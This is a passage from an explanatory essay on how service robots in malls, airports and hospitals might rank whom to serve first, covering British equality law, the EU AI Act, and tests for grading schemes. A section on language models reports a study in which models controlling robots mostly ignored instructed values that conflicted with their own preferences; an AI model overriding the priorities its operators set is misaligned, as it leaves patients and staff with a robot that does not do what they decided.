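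The law covers motor vehicles and danger to life, so it doesn't apply to a robot choosing whom to guide to the pharmacy. Extending it unchanged to such robots would also be a mistake. Everybody in the path of a car has the same need not to be hit, so a disability gives no reason to treat anyone differently. In a queue, a disability can make waiting much harder, and a ban on considering physical constitution would then stop the robot from helping the person who most needed it.

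### Age and disability in British services

Discrimination law is closer to the robot's situation, because it covers ordinary services. Great Britain's main statute, the Equality Act 2010, applies to shopping malls, airports and hospitals. It forbids service providers from discriminating by characteristics including age and disability, but treats these two differently.

Take the mall robot again, and suppose Alice is 35 and Bob is 75. If a grade for old age puts Bob first, the mall has treated Alice less favourably because of her age. This is direct discrimination unless the mall can show that the grade is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Sparing frail people a long wait is surely a legitimate aim. Whether the grade is proportionate would depend partly on whether the robot could have asked about frailty instead. (A separate exception allows concessions for an age group,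 such as cheaper tickets for pensioners, and a lawyer might argue that it covers a better place in the queue.)

A hospital that put younger adults first would have to pass the same test, and it is hard to think of a legitimate aim for bringing them water sooner. Even if 95 percent of people surveyed approved of the grade, the hospital would still have to show what the grade was for and why nothing less discriminatory would do. The ban on age discrimination in services protects only adults, so a toddler couldn't use it to complain about waiting. But a grade that favoured parents with small children could still put older people at a disadvantage and require justification.

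Treating a disabled person more favourably is not disability discrimination against somebody who isn't disabled, so Alice could not complain on that ground if Bob went first because he used a wheelchair. Providers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, so a strict queue could be unlawful if it made people who can't stand wait on their feet, even though it treats everyone alike.

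Personal profiles would probably not protect an operator. If an airport's robot kept disabled travellers waiting because other users had given them low grades, the airport would still be providing the service.

### Triage under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals mainly with how organisations build and supervise certain systems, and gives little guidance on which characteristics may count towards priority. Its Annex III lists uses that the EU treats as high-risk, including evaluating emergency calls, setting priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical help, and sorting emergency patients by how urgently they need care (triage). High-risk systems can still be used, subject to duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

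These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety legislation already covers, such as medical devices.

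A robot that sorted patients arriving at an emergency department would probably be high-risk, and a guide robot in a mall probably would not. A ward robot that chooses which of two patients gets medicine first is harder to classify, because it prioritizes patients but may never handle an emergency.

Whether the Act covers a robot could also depend on the method behind its grades. The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A robot that adds up grades from a form might therefore fall outside it, while one that learns its weights from paired comparisons would be more likely to fall within it, even if both ranked the same patient last.

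## What must be tested before grades govern a real robot

A grade for pain can fail even if the hospital has a good reason to count pain and the law allows it. Patients may have misread the question, a camera may miss the person who is suffering, or someone who wants a magazine may claim to be in severe pain. Each test below catches a different failure, so passing one doesn't make up for failing another. Researchers already use most of these tests somewhere, but the sequence as a whole is an inference from the robot, crash and transplant studies, not an existing standard.

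| Test | Failure it catches | Result that counts against use | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and completeness | People misread a condition, or the list leaves one out | Raters can't predict what their grades will do, or keep naming a missing condition | Established in surveys; the prediction task is an inference |
| Sampling | The people who would wait had little say | Too few of them answered to report their views separately | Established; this stopping rule is an inference |
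| Prediction | The grades misrepresent the person who gave them | They predict new choices no better than a simple rule | Established |
| Sensitivity | A tiny change in a grade changes who goes first | Many requests, or serious ones, depend on a single point | Established for planning models; an inference for personal grades |
| Real conduct | People reject in a queue what they chose on paper | Those who had to wait withdraw the grade | Established in psychology; an inference for robots |
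| Detection | The robot misses a condition or registers a false one | People in need do worse than under the default rule | Established for sensors |
| False claims | Lying pays | Testers get the robot with claims that nobody can check | An inference, borrowed from computer security |
| Simulation | The grades together produce an absurd order | Staff reject the order, or one group falls far behind | Established in organ allocation |
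| Supervised trial | Whatever the earlier tests missed | Staff have to stop a serious mistake | Established in medicine |
| Monitoring and revision | A gap opens slowly after launch | The gap persists and nobody can correct the grades | Established in organ allocation |

### Understanding, completeness and sampling

People who grade conditions should be able to predict what a robot will do with their grades. A researcher can check this without a robot. The researcher shows Alice her grades, describes a woman who is in a hurry and anxious in crowds and a man with a health condition, and asks whom the robot would serve first. Alice's grades put the woman first, so if Alice expects the man to go first, she hasn't understood that the robot adds up the grades.

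Even if a list includes every relevant condition, the links between conditions and the robot's goals can be incomplete. In Reichert and colleagues' system, designers decide in advance which conditions count for each goal. If they forgot to link crowd anxiety to trips to the pharmacy, an anxious traveller would get no points for it on those trips, whatever grade people had given it, and the software would still pass verification. To find such gaps, a tester could switch on one condition at a time for every goal and ask users whether any condition that adds no points should add some.

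In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers how a hospital should share out critical-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic, but their sample included too few older people. Of the 193 people in the analysis, 78 percent were under 40 and only 6 percent, about 12 people, were between 50 and 69. The published age groups stop at 69, although patients older than that were in the most danger. A percentage based on 12 people has a margin of error of about 28 points, so the survey can't show what people aged 50 to 69 wanted, let alone anyone older.

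About half of the participants said they worked in health care. Johnston and colleagues consider health-care workers the ideal audience and acknowledge that the others may have lacked the knowledge to answer meaningfully. Because patients are the ones who wait, they would also have to be surveyed when gathering grades for a robot.

### Predicting choices that people have not yet made

Researchers usually check a set of weights by testing whether it predicts answers they held back. Market researchers do this routinely. Johnston and colleagues cite a study in which 330 people answered questions about laptop bags, and the researchers compared the predictions with held-back answers and with the bag each person finally picked.

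Grades should be tested on many questions, because a small test leaves their prediction rate uncertain. If Alice's grades predict 16 of 20 new choices, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. The grades should also be compared with a simpler rule. If "serve the more urgent person" predicts 15 of the 20, her other grades have added almost nothing. No one should expect a perfect score, because even an ideal model can predict only a person's usual answer, and people in the kidney studies departed from theirs up to a fifth of the time on some questions.

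Johnston and colleagues added a more demanding check, in which people judged the policy that the method recommended to them. They created 25 policies that scored patients by age and days spent waiting, and used British data from April to July 2020 to simulate what each would do. Participants saw the results: life-years saved, overall survival, and the survival rate and chance of a bed in each of six age groups. The method assumes that a person values a policy by giving each result a weight and adding up:

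value = weight₁ × result₁ + weight₂ × result₂ + …

It then narrows down the weights with a series of paired comparisons.

1. Start with every set of weights that contains no negative numbers and adds up to 1.
2. Show two policies. If the person prefers the first, discard the weights that put the second clearly ahead, with some allowance for inconsistent answers.
3. Find the policy with the best worst case under the remaining weights. If one policy could be worth 0.9 or 0.2 to this person and another 0.6 or 0.5, the method recommends the second.
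4. Pick the next question so that even the least helpful answer will leave this worst case as high as possible.

Each participant answered ten questions chosen this way and ten chosen at random, with three unrelated puzzles in between to clear their memory. Half started with the random questions. At the end, each participant chose between the policies recommended from the two sets of answers.

Of the 193 people, 38 had no preference, in some cases because the two policies were the same. The published difference of 33 people implies that 94 of the others preferred the policy from the adaptive questions and 61 preferred the policy from the random ones. The 21 percent advantage claimed in the abstract is therefore the gap between 61 and 39 percent of those who had a preference. This is a real improvement, but random questions still led to the better recommendation for the 39 percent. Johnston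 and colleagues don't claim that either policy was anyone's favourite among the 25.

Participants' speed is another reason for caution. They took 6.5 minutes on average, which leaves less than 19 seconds for each comparison of two policies with 14 results apiece. Adaptive questions also tend to concentrate on close cases, where answers were least stable in the kidney studies.

A hospital could still borrow the final step. It could show patients how long each group would wait under two sets of grades and ask which they prefer, rather than asking whether old age deserves a 3 or a 4. If patients chose against the grades they had given, the hospital would have a reason not to use those grades.

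### How much a single point can change

Sensitivity analysis involves changing the grades slightly and counting how often the decision changes. In the original mall case, Alice leads Bob by 7 to 2 under her own grades and by 8 to 4 under his, so a one-point change could not produce a tie. Suppose Bob also has a health condition, which Alice grades 5 and Bob grades 3. Her grades now produce a 7 to 7 tie, and his grades favour Alice by only 8 to 7.

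If Bob has the robot and Alice interrupts, his side accepts once the robot discloses both her child and her urgency, because U is 8 − 7 = 1. Lowering Bob's grade for small children from 5 to 4 makes U zero, so the default rule applies and Bob keeps the robot. The table shows the effects of this and three other one-point changes.

| Change | Alice against Bob, by her grades | Alice against Bob, by his grades | If Bob has the robot | If Alice has the robot |
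|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7–7 | 8–7 | Alice goes first | Alice keeps it |
| Bob gives small children 4, not 5 | 7–7 | 7–7 | Bob keeps it | Alice keeps it |
| Bob gives health conditions 4, not 3 | 7–7 | 8–8 | Bob keeps it | Alice keeps it |
| Alice gives small children 3, not 4 | 6–7 | 8–7 | Alice goes first | Bob goes first |
| Alice gives elderly people 3, not 2 | 7–8 | 8–7 | Alice goes first | Bob goes first |

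Alice and Bob each have four relevant grades, and the scale from 1 to 5 allows 14 one-point changes across all eight. Four of these changes reverse the result when Bob has the robot, and three reverse it when Alice has it. Neither person could reasonably be expected to grade precisely enough to separate a 4 from a 5.

The safe margin depends on how many grades are involved. If each of four grades could be one point too high or too low, the two totals could move four points relative to each other, and any lead of four or less would be in doubt. The original case involves only three grades and Alice leads by at least four points, so she would still be ahead. A designer could have the robot treat doubtful leads as ties, but if a large share of a day's requests ended in such ties, the grades would add little to the default rule.

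Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi ran this kind of test on their plans for nurses and hospital robots, and some numbers mattered far more than others. Extra weight on fairness raised the robots' energy use from 64 to 84 units and the penalty for assignments that nurses would dislike from 5 to 15. But when they halved their estimate of how much nursing work a robot saves, then raised it by half, the total shortage stayed within 0.1 of 82.8, a change too small to distinguish from the planning software's margin of error.

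One of Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi's results suggests that the test itself may be unreliable. When they put more weight on nurses' preferences, the penalty for disliked assignments rose from 5 to 12, although extra weight should normally lower it. They point to interactions between the parts of the formula and to the software running out of time, so it may not have found the best plan. A robot that plans a whole shift may have the same problem, although one that only adds up a few grades does not.

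### From answers on paper to a real queue

Alice may give old age a high priority grade in an app but resent losing the robot to an old man. Psychologists have studied this gap between hypothetical judgments and real reactions with versions of the trolley problem.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, put 192 students in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. A painful electric shock would reach the five mice in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mice were actually shocked. Of these students, 16 percent did not press the button, compared with 34 percent of another 83 students who read about the same situation and said what they would do.

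The students in front of the cages had also judged ten imaginary dilemmas a week or two earlier. Their judgements did not predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt. The students were on average 55 percent sure that no shock would come, so many of them did not fully believe the choice was real.

A common table of grades for a whole hospital requires a group's answers to match its conduct on average, and the 16 and 34 percent figures suggest they may not. For personal profiles, each person's answers must match that person's own conduct. The evidence on this is weaker, because no student faced both the written and the real version of the mouse dilemma.

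Answers to the imaginary dilemmas predicted the written choice and not the real one, but Evans and Brandt showed that the difference between these two results was not itself statistically significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept this in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* They say the study had too few participants for that comparison and call it "far from conclusive".

A later experiment with human victims was more encouraging. According to *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an earlier version of the study, 438 participants chose whether to let two people receive a painful shock or to shock a third person instead. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, the later version, reports that answers to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted what people did, and that about a third of participants switched when they faced the choice again, mainly to spread the harm more evenly.

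If a survey repeated the question, that switch would look like instability, but the person may be consistently following the principle that nobody should suffer twice in a row. The profiles in the airport and mall systems contain no entry for who waited last time. A test with several rounds would show whether users want one.

Results may not carry over from one setting to another. In the standard trolley story, people's judgement of an act is known to depend on the role of the person who performs it. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, found that this effect reversed when they moved the problem to a more familiar setting. A hospital therefore can't assume that grades collected for an airport, let alone for a car crash, will match what its patients want.

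There is a good argument that grades should be tested against people's judgments rather than their conduct. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) respond to the mouse study by arguing that few people ever face such a dilemma, but everyone judges those who do. Users of a service robot are in much the same position, since the robot makes the choice and they judge it. On this view, the hospital needs to know whether Alice still thinks the robot was right after she has lost her place, not whether she would give it up herself.

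A hospital could test whether people stand by their grades by collecting them and then letting a robot act on them in a staged queue. The hospital would choose at random who waits and who goes first, then ask both groups whether they want to change their grades. If those who waited withdrew a grade much more often than those who went first, its support would have come from people who didn't expect to have to wait. *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, by Colman, Gold and Pulford, criticised the mouse study for deceiving its participants. A queue needs no deception, because a real wait of a few minutes is harmless enough for most people, as long as anyone can stop taking part.

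Testers should also repeat the staged queue, swapping who has the robot at the start. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of trolley research, objects to classifying "do nothing" as a moral position. A participant who lets the robot carry on may approve of its choice or may just not have reacted in time, and only the swapped version can distinguish the two.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

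Staged queues are slow and expensive, so developers may be tempted to let language models answer for patients. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) used models this way to build a test for household robots, with 8,707 computer-generated pictures of homes and 59,612 possible robot actions. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall and crying, and the robot can clean the floor or comfort her.

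Han and colleagues gave the models the characteristics of real respondents to the World Values Survey, such as age, country and occupation. The models described a fictional household, listed the people the robot's decision would affect, and wrote each person's reaction to every action in the first person. Another step extracted the value behind the action from these reactions, for example "gentle deference to support elderly independence".

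Two of the researchers checked the automatic filters that removed poor material. The filters' decisions closely matched their own, with average F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.98 (a score of 1 means no wrong acceptances or rejections). But the checks covered whether a scene was realistic and whether a reaction supported the value attached to it, so a reaction can pass both even if no 80-year-old would feel that way.

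Where researchers have compared models' answers with people's, the match has been uneven. The four models in Ng and Kasneci's robot dilemmas, for instance, poorly reflected the differences between countries in the Moral Machine data. Even a model that matches people well on average could hide disagreement among them. Suppose 60 percent of patients would put the parent first and 40 percent the elderly man. A model that stood in for the patients and always picked the parent would match 60 percent of them, but a developer who relied on it would not learn that there was a minority to consider.

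Models are more useful for finding questions than for answering them. They could suggest conditions missing from a list, or write hundreds of awkward cases for the simulation. If a developer wants to use their answers, it should first ask real patients a sample of the same questions and compare the results group by group, including how much people disagree. Developers will be most tempted to use a model for the groups that are hardest to recruit, but this comparison is least likely to be possible for those groups.

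Han and colleagues' main experiment concerns a different risk, which arises when a model controls the robot. They told ten models used in robotics which value to put first. When that value matched the action a model already preferred, the model picked a correct action 65 to 80 percent of the time. When the two conflicted, the figure fell to between 13 and 25 percent, compared with about 20 percent for picking at random. Even models that had correctly recognised which value an action served picked correctly only 16 to 29 percent of the time in these cases.

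A hospital could therefore collect excellent grades, give them to such a model as instructions and get a robot that mostly fails to follow them. Tests must include cases where the grades conflict with the model's existing tendencies. Additional training raised one model's score in these cases from 18 to 78 percent, but it still failed to follow more than one instruction in five. Software that simply adds up the grades would follow them every time.

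### Detection errors and false claims

Getting a person's condition wrong usually does more damage than getting a grade wrong. If the app misses Bob's health condition, he loses all 5 points that Alice gives it, and under her grades he loses 7–2 instead of tying. The test is to compare what the robot registers with what a nurse finds, separately for each condition and each group of patients.

How often a flag is wrong depends heavily on how common the condition is. In the invented week, 500 patients ask for a robot and 50 of them can't stand for ten minutes. A camera system that recognises 90 percent of those who can't stand and wrongly flags 10 percent of those who can would flag 45 people from each group, so half of the people who gain precedence wouldn't need it.

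| What gives precedence | People who need it and get it | People who need it and miss out | People who get it without needing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being over 75 | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| The camera system | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| The same accuracy, for a condition that only 10 of the 500 have | 9 | 1 | 49 |

The camera is better than age at finding people who can't stand, even though half of its alerts are false. With the rarer condition, more than four in five alerts are false. A manufacturer that advertises "90 percent accuracy" could be describing either case, so a hospital needs the numbers for its own patients. It also needs to know who the camera misses. If all five missed patients are people whose wheelchairs are hidden behind a desk, moving the camera may help more than adjusting any grade.

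The robot's handling of users' false claims needs a separate test, because even accurate sensors can't detect conditions that only the user can report. Reichert and colleagues leave deliberate lying to future work, which may include estimating how likely an unverified claim is to be true.

A designer can calculate how many points each lie would gain. In the original mall case, Alice has the robot and her needs total 7 by her own grades. If Bob falsely ticks "health condition" and "crowd anxiety", he gets 5 + 3 = 8 points by her grades, enough to take the robot if the robot discloses those two conditions first. Neither claim comes with a document that the robot could check.

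Testers could then try to get the robot by making any claim they like, while others in the queue tell the truth. If the liars regularly go ahead, the hospital has to check those claims, give them less weight or leave them out. A patient whose pain is real but invisible may fail a check, so the test should also count honest people whom the robot turns away. One compromise is to call a member of staff only when an unverified claim would change who goes first.

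### Looking at the whole order before anyone has to wait

Grades that each look reasonable can combine into an order that nobody would defend. This happened in Oregon in 1990, when a state commission published a draft list of treatments for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The commission ranked well over a thousand pairs of illness and treatment with a formula that divided cost by the size and duration of the benefit. It had asked residents by telephone how bad various symptoms were. The formula ranked capping a tooth about level with surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill. After an outcry, the commission replaced the list with one that relied more on its members' judgement.

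The formula had worked as designed. A tooth cap brings little benefit but costs so little that its ratio of benefit to cost matched that of a life-saving operation. A robot could make the same mistake if its designer scored requests by need per minute. With invented numbers, a magazine worth 1 point that takes one minute to deliver would rank above a painkiller worth 5 points that takes ten. The order would be wrong even if residents' answers about symptoms were accurate.

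A hospital can look for such results by replaying a month of past requests with the proposed grades. Staff would review the cases where the new order differs most from the order in which requests were actually handled, and compare waiting times for each group. Commissioners in Oregon could recognise an absurd ranking because they saw the whole list, but a nurse who sees one robot decision at a time may not notice that minor requests always come before serious ones.

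If staff reorder requests by hand until the list looks right, the final order reflects their intuitions instead of the grades that patients gave. Staff should record each change and the reason for it, then check whether a better condition or a different formula would produce the same order without manual changes.

A replay also can't show how people will respond. Once patients learn that urgency earns points, they may report more of it, and old records don't include that behaviour. The lung simulations had a similar problem. They predicted that transplants would fall, but transplants rose.

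### A supervised trial and what comes after it

In a first trial, the robot could recommend whom to serve while a member of staff decides. For at least some requests, staff should record their own choice before they see the recommendation. Johnston and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion more than a person's. If nurses see the recommendation first, they may agree with it only because they are busy.

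In the Moment, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, deals with a harder version of this problem in battlefield triage, where experienced medics may disagree about whom to treat first. The programme aims to measure how particular people make such decisions, build software that matches them, and test whether people are more willing to delegate to software that decides as they would. Willingness to delegate is worth measuring because staff will work around a robot they don't trust. But it can't replace the other tests, since a nurse who underrates older patients' pain may be happiest with a robot that does the same.

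A short trial without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If staff supervise 300 decisions and see no serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent (a rate of 1 percent would produce a clean run of 300 about 5 percent of the time). At that rate, a robot handling a hundred requests a day would make one serious mistake a day on average. The hospital should set beforehand how many decisions it needs to watch and which mistakes would end the trial. Fixed rules and an emergency bell protect against the worst mistakes, such as leaving a patient in danger, better than any number of supervised runs.

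Monitoring afterwards can detect smaller problems that build up. Suppose waiting times typically vary by about eight minutes and one patient in ten uses a wheelchair. At a hundred requests a day, a two-minute gap between wheelchair users and everyone else would be distinguishable from chance after about a week. For a group that makes up one patient in a hundred, the same gap would take about nine weeks to detect. A hospital that reviews its figures monthly could easily miss the gap for the smaller group, so small groups need a longer record and a direct way to complain.

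When the gap is real, somebody must have the authority to change the grades, as the lung committee did for blood type. Each change requires a new replay and sensitivity test, because adding a point for wheelchair users may make another group lose its place. If the hospital adds a condition or moves the robot to a different ward, it would have to ask people for new grades, since they will have graded the old list with the old ward in mind.
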